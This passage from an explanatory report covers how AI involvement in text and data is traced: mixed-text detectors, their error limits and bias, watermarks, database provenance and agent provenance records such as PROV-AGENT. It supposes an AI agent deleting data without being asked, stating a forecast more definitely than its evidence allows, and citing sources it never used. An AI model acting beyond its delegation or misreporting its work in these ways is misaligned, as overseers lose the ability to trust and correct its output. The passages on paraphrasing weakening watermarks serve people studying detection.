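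The edit that caused the trouble would add nothing to the score, because MixDetect labels only words that are still in the text. Model B deleted "up to", and every word of the remaining phrase, "40 homes at risk", counts as kept.

Pictures offer physical clues that text lacks. A camera sensor leaves a faint noise pattern across the whole frame, and saving a photo as a JPEG leaves regular compression traces. A generated patch often interrupts both, so a program can sometimes outline the part that AI changed. Resizing, re-saving or taking a screenshot weakens these clues, and some AI editors regenerate the entire image even when the user asks for a change in one corner. An outline also doesn't show whether the change matters, since a small patch can cover up either a speck of dust or a weapon.

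### Whose content, and whose wording?

Some researchers ask separately where a text's content came from and where its wording came from. Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Content and Expression*, introduced a collection called HART that sorts texts in this way:

| Content | Wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | an essay written without AI |
| Human | AI | a person's draft, polished by AI |
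| AI | Human | an AI draft, reworked to sound human |
| AI | AI | an AI draft, left as it is |

One detection method examines content and wording separately, because content tends to stay the same when text is rephrased. In detecting AI content regardless of wording, it achieved an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.705 for existing detectors.

*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), which uses the same collection, explains that a text's "content" label depends on who produced the draft. By that standard, the flood article has AI content and partly human wording, because Model A wrote the draft and Ana reworked it. If content means facts, the labels almost reverse, since nearly all the facts came through Ana and most of the wording is machine-made. "Human" wording is also a loose term in HART, because models or other software revised some of the reworked drafts.

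In *D2C-Routing*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a system to assess the origin of a text's content and wording separately and then combine the results. For content, the system uses how people and things recur through the text and how its sentences relate to one another. For wording, it uses features such as vocabulary, rhythm and punctuation. With the false-positive rate held to 1% for each of the four types of text, their best system correctly identified 86% of texts on average.

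AI drafts in human wording were the hardest to classify. A single-model version identified the origin of their content correctly 95% of the time, but the origin of their wording only 64% of the time. The system also transferred badly to MixSet, another collection of mixed texts, where its AUROC was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Readers can therefore infer little from the 86% about how the system would do on a newspaper's website.

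Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, study more directly who supplied the ideas. They collected 12,660 human reviews of 4,057 scientific papers, mostly in machine learning and all from before 2022. Three language models then wrote new reviews in three ways: paraphrasing a human review, expanding a few human criticisms into a full review, and working from the paper alone. For the first two kinds, GPT-4o labelled each sentence human, hybrid or AI according to whether its meaning followed fully, partly or not at all from the human material.

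Even paraphrasing introduced new ideas. GPT-4o judged that 5.5% to 8.8% of the paraphrased sentences had no support in the human review, depending on the model that wrote the paraphrase. An "only polished by AI" label on such a review would have been slightly inaccurate, even though it honestly described the request.

Zou and colleagues built a detector that reached F1 scores of 92 to 94 (out of 100) on the original sentences. When they had GPT-4o remove stylistic habits from the AI-written sentences and reduce each one to a plain statement of its point, the scores fell to between 66 and 68. Much of the detector's earlier success had therefore come from style. Even the lower scores may overstate how well it works without stylistic cues, because the human-written reviews kept their original style.

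The human and AI points also differed in substance. Of the AI's points, 44.5% could have been made without reading the paper and 38.6% were already stated in it. Human points drew on outside knowledge 28.0% of the time and AI points 2.7%. Part of this gap may come from the experiment's design, since the models saw only the paper, or the paper and some human criticisms. A model that could search the literature would have more outside knowledge to draw on.

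The detector also relied heavily on neighbouring sentences, which usually have the same origin. Its score was 0.96 when the sentences on either side of the target came from the same kind of source, but dropped to 0.53 when they came from different kinds. It therefore did worst where human and AI contributions alternate, as they do in the flood article.

### The limit on any detector

Better software can improve these results only up to a point. Schnell (2026) explains why in *Who Wrote This?* with two imaginary lotteries. One draws human texts and the other draws AI texts, and their probabilities of drawing a given text *x* are P_H(x) and P_A(x), respectively. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose a lottery, draws a text, and asks a detector which lottery it came from.

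The best possible detector knows both lotteries perfectly and always picks the one more likely to produce that text. It is wrong whenever the text came from the less likely one. Its error rate is therefore half the overlap between the lotteries:

R = ½ Σ min(P_H(x), P_A(x)).

The *total variation distance*, TV, measures how far apart the lotteries are:

TV = ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|.

It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. The smaller of two numbers is half of their sum minus their difference, and each lottery's probabilities add up to 1, so the overlap is 1 − TV. This gives

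R = ½ (1 − TV).

The best detector is wrong 5% of the time when the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.9, and 40% of the time when it is 0.2. It can be perfect only if a person and a machine could never write the same text.

Mixing human and AI sentences makes detection harder because the mixture is closer to human writing than pure AI text is. Suppose each sentence of a mixed article has a one-in-five chance of coming from the AI distribution, P_A, and otherwise comes from the human distribution, P_H. The mixed distribution is then 0.8P_H + 0.2P_A, so the TV between mixed and human sentences is a fifth of the TV between AI and human sentences. If the TV between AI and human sentences is 0.5, the best detector is wrong about one sentence in four when telling human from AI, and wrong 45% of the time when judging from one sentence whether an article is mixed or human.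 More sentences can provide more evidence, but Schnell points out that length alone doesn't guarantee an error rate close to zero.

No detector can distinguish two writing processes that produce exactly the same words. Ana could have typed "40 homes at risk" herself, and a reader who has only the published article cannot know that she didn't.

The lotteries also require agreement on what counts as an AI text. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) recorded every edit and AI request while 99 people wrote more than 350 texts, some with AI help. Even with the complete history, whether a text counted as AI or human could depend on the definition, as it did for the flood article under the four rules. Detectors often did well only under particular definitions.

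### Who gets wrongly accused?

People writing in a second language may use a narrower vocabulary and more familiar constructions, which makes their prose more predictable and more likely to be classified as AI-written by some detectors. In a 2023 study described by Schnell, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. After the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%.

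That result doesn't apply to every detector. Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test, and found almost no errors and no disadvantage for non-native writers. Training and testing the detectors on the same kind of essay probably helped.

A much larger study, Park, Jeong and Kim's *Style as a Confound* (2026), used 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers, each in its original form and after professional editing. On the originals from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. The same human edits raised the rate for some detectors and lowered it for others. Fast-DetectGPT's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while MAGE's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents. The study also has no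 comparison group of native writers, so it can't show which group is falsely flagged more often. It does show that a writer's risk of a false accusation depends greatly on which detector someone uses.

A detector with a low false-positive rate may still be wrong about most of the essays it flags if few essays are AI-generated. In Schnell's example, a detector catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 100 out of 10,000 essays are AI-generated, it will flag 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so a flagged essay has only about a 16% chance of being AI-generated. If half the essays were AI-generated, that chance would be 95%.

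### What survives of a watermark?

A watermark is evidence that the generator adds to the text as it produces it, so detection doesn't depend on guesses about style. In August 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced a text watermark to comply with European law. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method. A model often has several equally good choices for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally a random number determines which one it uses. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Readers see nothing unusual, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

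The mark lasts only as long as enough of those words do. The table combines Anthropic's explanation with research findings collected in *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026):

| What happens | What remains of the watermark |
|---|---|
| A person lightly edits an AI text | usually some of it |
| Someone mixes AI passages into human text | a detectable mark, if enough marked words remain |
| A second model paraphrases the text | a much weaker mark |
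| Someone replaces every word | nothing |
| An AI tool corrects only the grammar of a human text | a mark on the few corrected words, perhaps too few to detect |

*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) states that watermarks survive paraphrasing better than ordinary detection does, but it also cites a proof that no strong watermark can withstand unlimited rewriting. A second model may also add its own watermark. If Claude translates a text, for instance, the translation carries Claude's watermark because Claude chose every word.

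A detected watermark doesn't prove that Claude wrote the text, because the mark can also appear on text that Claude only proofread, translated or summarised, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Nor can the watermark distinguish text that Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, a distinction that is also the hardest for EditLens. *Watermarks Without Verification* notes that few error rates have been published for text that a person wrote and a model then edited.

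A missing watermark proves even less, because Anthropic's key can't identify text from another company's model. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's watermarking focused mainly on images and audio. Most readers can't check for Anthropic's watermark themselves, because Anthropic currently offers the check only to selected organisations, such as regulators, news media and fact-checkers.

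Newer research tries to locate the marked parts of a text. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) looks for the individual words that still carry evidence after human editing. In *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking*, Xie, Siddeek and colleagues (2025) divide the vocabulary into groups and make the model follow a fixed pattern of groups as it writes. A break in the pattern suggests that somebody changed the text there. If Model A had used this method, the newspaper might be able to find many of Ana's replacements without the draft.

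An ordinary watermark would probably still be detectable in Model A's part of the flood article, because 300 of the model's words are unchanged. It might not be detectable in Model C's summary, because 50 words may be too few.

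## How do databases trace a result back to its inputs?

Database software can record a result's history while computing it, because the software carries out every step itself. Detectors and watermarks, by contrast, try to recover a text's history after the text is finished. The database's record can show whether AI was involved in producing a claim and, separately, whether the claim depends on AI.

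A database stores facts in tables, usually with one fact to a row. A *query* is a request that combines rows from these tables into a table of results. Suppose that, a week after the flood article, the newspaper has three tables, each with a row about a street called Mill Lane:

| Row | Who or what made it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | Ana, from an interview | the official says Mill Lane was under water |
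| s2 | an AI model, from aerial photos | homes in Mill Lane are damaged |
| s3 | council inspectors, from visits | homes in Mill Lane are damaged |

Ana asks the database for every street that the official says was under water and at least one damage table lists as damaged. The software merges the two damage tables (a *union*), then matches each street in the merged list with the same street in the interview table (a *join*). Mill Lane appears in the results, so the newspaper can report that it flooded and homes there are damaged.

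### Why, where and how

The simplest record of this query is its lineage, which for Mill Lane is rows s1, s2 and s3. This lineage is accurate, but it doesn't show that either damage table would have been enough without the other.

Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) introduced two records that are more precise in *Why and Where*. *Why-provenance* lists the sets of input rows that suffice to produce a result. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009) call each such set a witness in their survey, *Provenance in Databases*. Mill Lane has two minimal witnesses, {s1, s2} and {s1, s3}. The set of all three rows also suffices, but it isn't minimal, because Mill Lane would still appear if either s2 or s3 were removed.

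*Where-provenance* identifies the cell from which the database copied a value. If the query takes the street's name from the interview table, the words "Mill Lane" come from s1. If it takes the name from the merged damage list, they come from s2 and s3, although the printed result is identical. As Cheney and colleagues show, two queries that always give the same results can differ in where-provenance. Where-provenance is the database counterpart of origin, while why-provenance is closer to causal responsibility. ProvSQL, an add-on for the database system PostgreSQL, leaves where-provenance off by default because recording individual cells slows every query.

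The most detailed of these records is *how-provenance*. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, give each input row a symbol and apply two rules. When a query needs two rows jointly, as in a join, their symbols are multiplied. When a result has alternative derivations, as after a union, the symbols are added. For Mill Lane this gives

s1 · (s2 + s3) = s1·s2 + s1·s3.

Each term is one way to reach the claim. The first uses the interview and the AI's table, and the second uses the interview and the inspectors' table. To test what the claim needs, Ana can put in 1 for a row she accepts and 0 for a row she wants to do without:

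| s1 | s2 | s3 | s1·s2 + s1·s3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | two ways to reach the claim |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | the claim stands without the AI's table |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | the claim stands, but only through the AI's table |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | the claim falls without the interview |

AI touched this claim, because s2 appears in one of its terms. But the claim doesn't depend on AI, because the term s1·s3 remains when s2 is zero. Under the any-touch rule, the newspaper would have to label the claim "AI", and a reader who distrusts AI might dismiss something the council's inspectors saw themselves.

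In an example this small, the two minimal witnesses would have led Ana to the same conclusion. The polynomial is more informative when a query uses a row more than once or reaches a result by several routes. Green and colleagues compare two results that share the same contributing rows, r and s, but have different polynomials:

2r² + rs and 2s² + rs.

If r turns out to be unreliable and someone sets it to zero, the first result disappears, while the second keeps 2s². A plain list of contributing rows would be the same for both results. The team wanted this kind of record for ORCHESTRA, a data-sharing system. According to Green and colleagues' slides, the record was meant to help set conditions on which data to trust and to carry deletions through to the results that had relied on the deleted data.

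The symbols can also stand for things other than presence and absence. Ana could grade the interview and the inspections "high" and the AI's table "low". If multiplication takes the lower of two grades and addition takes the higher, the claim gets "high", because one of its routes uses only high-grade sources. The database needs to compute the polynomial only once, and Ana can fill in different values later. Green and colleagues prove that this gives the same answer as running the query on graded rows from the start, if the addition and multiplication obey certain ordinary laws of algebra.

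The zero test shows whether the claim can still be derived without a given source, not whether the claim is true or how much blame each source deserves for an error. It also doesn't trace how the rows with symbols were themselves produced. Suppose the inspectors visited only streets that the AI had already listed as damaged. Their row would then depend on the AI's row and on the visit, v, so s3 = s2·v. The polynomial becomes s1·s2 + s1·s2·v, which is zero when s2 is zero. If nobody had recorded how the inspectors chose their streets, the test would have wrongly shown that the claim didn't depend on the AI.

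Deleting an input can change a total without removing it. If the newspaper counts 40 damaged homes, deleting one from the table changes the count to 39. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) notes that ordinary polynomials do not capture this, and uses an extension that pairs each contributing value with its own provenance. The 40 becomes a sum of 40 ones, each paired with the row for one home, and setting a row to zero removes its one from the count.

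### When many people edit the same database

Software performs every step of a query, but much of the flood article's history consists of edits. The closest older parallel is the *curated database*, a collection that experts build by copying entries from elsewhere, correcting them and adding their own. Buneman and Tan (2018), in *Data Provenance*, recall that biologists on the Human Genome Project complained of losing track of where their data had come from, despite their training in careful record-keeping. The information existed in some form, but they couldn't easily find out simple things such as who had entered a number and when.

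In *Provenance Management in Curated Databases*, Buneman, Chapman and Cheney (2006) describe a biologist who loses track of where her data came from. She copies protein records from one public database into her own, renames some fields, adds publication details from a second source and other data from a third, and corrects a wrong reference number. A year later she finds two entries that conflict. She can't remember where the odd one came from, and the source databases have since changed, so repeating her search gives different results. She may have to discard the data or spend hours looking for the correct values.

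Their remedy is an editing program that logs every insertion, deletion and copy. Each line of the log has a transaction number, the type of operation, the location it affected and, for a copy, the location of the source. A second table can hold the user's identity and the time of each transaction. A curator can use these records to find out who first entered a value (in their example, "who entered your telephone number incorrectly"), which copies brought it to its present place, and who has changed anything within an entry.

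Buneman and colleagues measured the time and storage needed to log everything, using simulated sequences of up to 14,000 edits, about what four curators might produce in six months. The simplest version of the log increased the time for an update by up to 28%. They then shortened the log in two ways: the program recorded only the net changes each time the user committed a batch of edits, and it recorded a copied group of items once instead of item by item. The extra time typically fell to less than 5–10% per operation, and the log took up between a fifth and a seventh of its earlier space. The sequences were random because realistic records of manual editing were hard to collect, so the experiment was more a test of feasibility than a forecast for any particular database.

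A log of this kind, applied to single words, would record Model B's deletion of "up to", which MixDetect can't find in the finished text. But if the newspaper committed only once, after both Model A's draft and Model B's edit, the log would omit the deletion. It records only net changes between committed versions, and the phrase would have been added and removed between two of them.

The log also doesn't cover what happened to an entry before it reached the database. If the entry came from a source that keeps no record, the curator can see where she copied it from but not its earlier history. Rewording causes a different problem, because it is neither a copy nor an independent insertion. When Model B rewrote 100 of Ana's words, a log limited to these operations would have shown that her words disappeared and new ones arrived, but not how their meanings were related.

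### When a language model answers the query

Some newer database systems, such as LOTUS, Palimpzest and DocETL, let users describe part of a query in ordinary language and have a language model carry it out. *Sema* (2026) defines five such operations: filtering rows, extracting information from them, joining them, ordering them and combining them into a single answer.

How much lineage the software can record depends on what the model receives. In a filter, the software gives the model M one row t and a condition e, and keeps the row if M(t, e) is true. The software can record which row led to the result because the model received no other. In the combining operation, the model receives all the rows together, M({t₁, …, tₙ}, e), and returns one answer. The software can record the rows that went in and the answer that came out, but not which rows the model used.

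The rules for polynomials work because a join always needs both of its rows and a union always offers alternatives. A language model follows no such fixed rule. It might use one sentence of its input and ignore the rest, or combine details from several pages. It may also draw on its training, even when it is used as a filter. For example, a model asked whether Mill Lane is near the river might answer from something it learned in training, which has no row in the database and therefore no symbol.

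One cautious fallback is to treat every output as dependent on every input. Suppose Ana pastes all three rows into a chatbot and asks which streets were flooded and damaged. The fallback gives s1·s2·s3. Setting s2 to zero makes the product zero, so the claim appears to depend on the AI's table, even though the inspectors' table would have been enough. If the input is a long document, a reader would have to check all of it. The fallback can also miss an influence, since the model's training isn't among the inputs.

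Developers can at least keep exact records of the steps around the model. *TOKI* (2026) deals with long-term memory in AI agents, where a model may have to choose which of two contradictory stored facts to keep. It records that decision with the kind of provenance Green and colleagues devised, so the replaced fact can still be recovered. An auditor could then see which fact the model rejected, but not why.

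### Removing inputs and asking again

Another approach is to estimate dependence by experiment. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, look for a small part of the input from which the same model gives the same answer. This is again a witness, but they have to find it by trial because they don't know the model's rules. They work with journalists on a statewide database of police use of force, covering more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. If a model names an officer from a 35-page file, a journalist has to check whether the name is right.

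Testing every combination of sentences would take 2ⁿ attempts for n sentences. Even removing one sentence at a time from the full text took over two hours for a document of about 9,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and cost more than 100 times as much as the original question. The BLIP program first divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. It gives the model the top-ranked block, then the top two, and so on, switching to a faster search if this takes too long. Once the model gives the original answer again, BLIP deletes sentences from the end of the remaining text, one at a time or in growing batches, and keeps each deletion that leaves the answer intact. It stops when removing any single remaining sentence would change the answer.

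Lin and colleagues tested several methods on five collections, each with 500 pairs of a question and a document:

| How the passage was chosen | How often it reproduced the answer |
|---|---|
| The 10% of the text most similar to the question | 49–78% |
| Gemini 2 Flash named the relevant sentences | 37–68% |
| GPT-4o mini named them | 59–71% |
| GPT-4o named them | 65–79% |
| BLIP | 100% |

The ranges show the lowest and highest results across the collections. BLIP scores 100% by construction because it returns only passages that have passed this test. When two answers are worded differently, a language model judges whether they mean the same thing. Such judges were about 94% accurate on a separate set of sentence pairs. The models that named their own sources are several generations old, so current ones may do better.

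The passages averaged 3% to 11% of the document, and finding one cost about 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question. A more independent test used questions about tables for which the correct rows were already known. BLIP returned exactly those rows in 96–100% of cases, compared with 58–83% when models named the rows themselves. In a user study, eight people rated the usefulness of BLIP's passages at 4.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by similarity.

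A passage that is enough to produce an answer may still be poor evidence for it. When a model is asked for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, it answers 3, and BLIP could return only the number 3 from that list as the provenance. When asked what year a scientific paper appeared, a model may give the same answer from the reference list alone as from the whole paper, even though the year in the list belongs to a different paper. Lin and colleagues discuss both cases and leave it to a person to decide whether a passage supports the answer.

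The Mill Lane claim also shows that BLIP's result can depend on the order of the inputs. Suppose a model receives s1, s2 and s3 in that order and reasons exactly as the database did. If all three rows reach BLIP's deletion phase, it removes s3 first and the answer survives. It then can't remove s2, so it returns {s1, s2}, and the claim seems to depend on AI. If the two damage tables were in the opposite order, it would return {s1, s3}, and the claim would seem free of AI. An extension of BLIP searches for several passages, but it isn't guaranteed to find them all. The simpler test of removing each input once and putting it back is worse here. The answer survives the removal of either s2 or s3 alone, so both damage tables look irrelevant, although the claim fails if both are removed.

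Adding input can also change a model's answer, whereas adding rows never removes a result from a query that uses only joins and unions. Lin and colleagues took passages that were sufficient for an answer, added back random parts of the original text, and found that the answer stayed the same in 88% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. A model that learned an answer in training may also give it with no input at all. Removing the input can expose such a case, but it can't identify which training document the answer came from.

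BLIP works on one model call at a time. Applied to the flood article's summary, it might well trace Model C's false sentence to the phrase "40 homes at risk", and anyone comparing the two would see the mistake. It would not reveal that "up to" was missing, because those words were not in Model C's input.

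## How do scientific workflow systems record which agent did what?

Tracing one model call can't explain an error that began several steps earlier, and laboratories have the same problem with ordinary software. A scientific result may depend on dozens of programs, each working on the previous one's output, so a wrong setting early on can spoil everything after it. Such a series of computing steps is a *workflow*, and a workflow system is software that runs the steps and passes data between them. *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) explains that descriptions of these steps came to make up much of a result's provenance as datasets grew and analysis became more automated. Laboratories record their runs to trace a result, repeat the work, judge its quality and find out who is accountable for it.

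Leo and colleagues distinguish *prospective provenance*, the planned steps and the data and software each one needs, from *retrospective provenance*, the record of a particular run. The record includes the run's settings, the programs that ran, whether they succeeded, and their outputs. A plan might call for 12 samples, while the record shows that a program failed on the ninth. When an AI agent does the work, the plan may be little more than an instruction, because the agent chooses its steps as it goes. In that case, most of the useful information is in the retrospective record.

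### The W3C PROV model

Many workflow systems base their records on PROV, a general provenance model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, adopted in April 2013. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) divides a history into entities, activities and agents. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file, a printed book or an idea. An *activity* happens over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is something that "bears some form of responsibility" for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.

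An entity has some fixed features, so several entities may be needed to represent something that changes. In one of W3C's examples, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge are different entities, connected by the activity of driving. Similarly, a draft and its edited version are two entities, connected by the activity of editing.

Suppose a hydrologist, Priya, gives an AI agent a file of river levels and asks for tomorrow's peak. The AI agent runs a forecasting program, which estimates a peak of 4.2 metres, with a likely range of 3.4 to 5.0. The AI agent then writes a short report. Six PROV relations cover most of this history:

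| Relation | What it records | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| used | an activity took an entity as input | forecasting used the river levels |
| wasGeneratedBy | an activity produced an entity | the estimate wasGeneratedBy forecasting |
| wasDerivedFrom | an entity came from an earlier one | the report wasDerivedFrom the estimate |
| wasAssociatedWith | an agent had a role in an activity | forecasting wasAssociatedWith the program and the AI agent |
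| wasAttributedTo | an agent bears some responsibility for an entity | the report wasAttributedTo the AI agent |
| actedOnBehalfOf | an agent carried out an activity for another agent | the AI agent actedOnBehalfOf Priya |

Anyone checking the report can trace its data back through the writing that produced it, the estimate and the forecasting to the river levels. They can also trace responsibility from the forecasting program to the AI agent, then to Priya, and then to the laboratory that employs her.

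An activity's output doesn't always derive from everything the activity used. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. Painting used the paint and produced the picture, but the picture would not normally count as derived from that paint. PROV has no rule for when one entity derives from another, so the person or software writing the record has to decide.

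### Acting on someone's behalf

The actedOnBehalfOf relation lets a record show that software was working for a person or an organisation. W3C calls this *delegation*. One agent receives authority and responsibility to act for another, and the agent it represents keeps some responsibility for the outcome. In W3C's example, a student publishes a web page about a university department. Which student published it may not matter, but the fact that the department asked for it may matter a great deal. In Priya's case, the trail leads from the AI agent that wrote the report to a person who can explain the request and a laboratory that can correct the forecast.

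PROV's definition of an agent uses "responsibility" loosely, to cover both causing a result and being accountable for it. The forecasting program caused the result, while the laboratory is accountable for it. Listing a program as an agent therefore doesn't mean that anyone could hold the program to account.

W3C's PROV standard does not divide responsibility along a chain of agents. In one W3C example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for the department chair, who acts for the university. All of them are responsible in some way, but the record does not specify "who bears responsibility and to what degree".

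A delegation link can name the activity it covers, which is useful when an AI agent does something nobody asked for. Suppose Priya's AI agent deletes the three highest river levels as errors before it runs the forecast. A good record would list the deletion as a separate activity, associate it with the AI agent, and limit Priya's delegation to forecasting and report-writing. If the delegation link named no activity, readers couldn't tell whether it covered the deletion.

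Priya could also attach her written instructions as a *plan*, which in PROV is an entity with its own provenance. An auditor could compare the plan with the run and see that Priya never told the AI agent to drop any readings.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) documents how its human authors and Anthropic's Claude divided the work. Claude helped write a set of skill files for checking research results, carried out the example run through its tool connections, and drafted the paper. The humans directed the work, revised the draft and took full responsibility for its content. They also published the inputs, the raw tool outputs and a ledger of events, so readers can examine what Claude did in the run, which a general statement that AI had helped would not have allowed.

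### Plans, human steering and packaged runs

PROV is general enough to describe a painting or a car, so researchers have extended it for laboratory work. PROV can record a plan but doesn't specify how to describe the plan's steps. One extension, ProvONE, describes both a workflow's planned steps and the runs that carry them out.

Another extension, PROV-DfA, records human steering, such as when scientists watching a long simulation change a setting before it finishes. A record of only the final settings would not show that change. *Tracking of Online Parameter Fine-tuning in Scientific Workflows* describes saving the values before and after the change, the reason for it, and related data from the run. Scientists can then find out, for example, how a person's intervention affected processing time.

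Workflow Run RO-Crate packages the record with the run's inputs, outputs and code. It offers three levels of detail. The simplest describes programs that someone may have run by hand, one after another. The next describes a whole workflow as a single event, and the most detailed describes every step inside it.

Leo and colleagues designed their format to require as little information as possible, so that it would be easier to adopt. When they wrote, six workflow systems had implemented it, while only one program supported CWLProv, an earlier and more demanding format. They suspect that a main reason for CWLProv's limited support was that it was difficult to implement.

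Unlike PROV, RO-Crate reserves its "agent" field for people and organisations and puts software in a separate "instrument" field. In the river example, Priya would be the agent, and both the AI agent and the forecasting program would be instruments. This ties each action to someone who can answer for it, but it also puts an AI agent that chose to discard data in the same category as a program that sorts a list.

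### What PROV-AGENT adds

PROV has no specific category for a prompt or a model's response. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, August 2025) introduced such categories. Some software for building AI agents already logged prompts and responses, but typically kept them separate from the rest of the workflow's history. *PROV-AGENT* combines them in one record, so a user can trace a result back through a model's response to the original sensor data.

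PROV-AGENT makes the AI agent a subtype of PROV's agent and adds two kinds of activity, the tool call and the model call. For each model call, it records the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings, such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. It attributes the response to the AI agent. PROV's wasInformedBy relation connects a tool call to any model call whose output it relied on. The record can also include where each task ran and how much computing power it used.

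An open-source program called Flowcept records which agent did what while a workflow runs. Developers add a tag called a decorator to each tool's code, and Flowcept saves the tool's inputs and outputs. They also send model calls through a wrapper, a layer of code that copies the prompt, the response and the model's details. Flowcept combines these records in one database, which users can search in ordinary language during the run.

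Souza and colleagues designed their demonstration around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors collect data as the printer builds a part layer by layer. A physics model predicts the effects of several control choices on the coming layers, and another program scores the choices. An AI agent then asks the language model GPT-4o to pick one. Each choice influences the next, so a single mistake could spread through thousands of layers. The record can answer five sorts of question:

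| Question | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| What data led to this decision? | back through the tool call, scores and physics model to the sensors |
| What were the options for layer 2, and why did the AI agent choose this one? | in the scores and the language model's response |
| What prompt came before a surprising decision? | in the model call behind that decision |
| Which later decisions did this one affect? | forward through every decision that used it |
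| Where did faulty data begin, and where did it go? | backward to its source and forward to the affected results |

Someone must notice a surprising or faulty decision before tracing it, and locating the faulty step in a long log is a separate problem.

Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. It showed that such questions can be asked, but not how well the system performs. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, and the example queries used a workflow that imitated the printing process. The paper gives no figures for how much recording slows a run, how many steps the record misses, or how often its links are wrong. Buneman, Chapman and Cheney had at least measured how much time and storage their much simpler editing log required.

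PROV-AGENT also records AI agents in more detail than people. As Souza and colleagues describe it, the system links people and organisations to a whole *campaign*, the broadest unit of work, but links prompts and responses to a particular AI agent. A laboratory could add actedOnBehalfOf links for individual tasks, because PROV-AGENT builds on PROV. But *Human--AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) points out that PROV-AGENT and similar systems organise their records around model calls and AI agents' actions. They leave out the user's situation when making a request and the user's assessment of the answer. Priya's record could therefore include every word the AI agent produced without showing whether she believed it.

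*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review, argues that whenever a model's output changes the course of an experiment, the record should explain why the workflow took that path. The record must therefore include the model's exact version and input, any measure of its confidence, the rule that turned its output into a decision, and the resulting action. The review calls PROV-AGENT a concrete step toward such records but notes that it is aimed mainly at AI agents built on large general-purpose models. A small classifier that decides which samples a laboratory should retest needs the same kind of record.

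### Does the evidence support the claim?

Even a complete record of steps can leave out whether the conclusion was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., June 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what AI agents do and on the research behind it, and proposes nine relations for these records. Three keep their PROV meanings, and four are stricter versions of PROV relations. The other two, Support and Contradict, have no counterpart in PROV because they require comparing the meaning of two pieces of content.

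Suppose the AI agent writes in its report that the river will peak at 4.2 metres. The forecasting program gave 4.2 metres as the middle of a range from 3.4 to 5.0, so its output doesn't support such a definite claim. The PROV links would be the same if the agent had included the range, because the report would still derive from the estimate. A reader could see the difference by opening both files, but the links would give them no reason to look. The flood article's summary has the same problem, because its false sentence derives from the article's body, which doesn't support it.

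Five of the relations that Wang and colleagues propose separate questions that people often run together:

| Question | Relation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Did this step receive the document? | Use | read the log |
| Would the step have gone differently without it? | Depend-on | run it again without the document, or track how the data flowed |
| Did the claim's content come from the document? | Derive | compare the two, or rely on the AI agent's own account |
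| Does the document justify the claim? | Support | have a person or a model judge both texts |
| Do two documents conflict? | Contradict | have a person or a model judge both texts |

An AI agent may receive ten documents and depend on only one. It may also depend on a document that doesn't justify its conclusion, such as a false note in its memory that prompts it to act. A record that didn't distinguish what the agent received, what it depended on, and what justified its conclusion would make an influence look like a justification.

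Wang and colleagues also want each link labeled with how it entered the record. Software can log a link directly, a person or model can infer it afterwards, or the AI agent can declare it. They consider declared links the weakest, because an AI agent can cite a document that it didn't use or that doesn't support its claim. The explanations that PROV-AGENT retrieves for a printing decision call for the same caution, because the model wrote them and they may not describe how it reached its answer.

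More detailed logging can't supply the missing relations. Wang and colleagues advise developers to log at the level of steps and spend the rest of their budget on making runs repeatable and on a procedure for judging support. Judging support won't be automatic, because judges have to agree beforehand how strong evidence must be to count as support, and they may still disagree about a particular claim.

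### How much did each agent contribute?

PROV can list everyone who took part without showing how much each of them did. In W3C's example of a panel discussion, the chair, panellists and audience members are all associated with the same activity. A record can add each agent's role, but the role "scientist" would fit Priya whether she spent a week designing the analysis or typed one sentence. Counting links would also be misleading, because an AI agent that makes 200 routine tool calls gets 200 links, while Priya may get only one for deciding which river to study.

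Approvals, such as Ben's in the flood article, are just as hard to interpret. PROV can record that an approval document ended an editing activity, but that entry doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the work.

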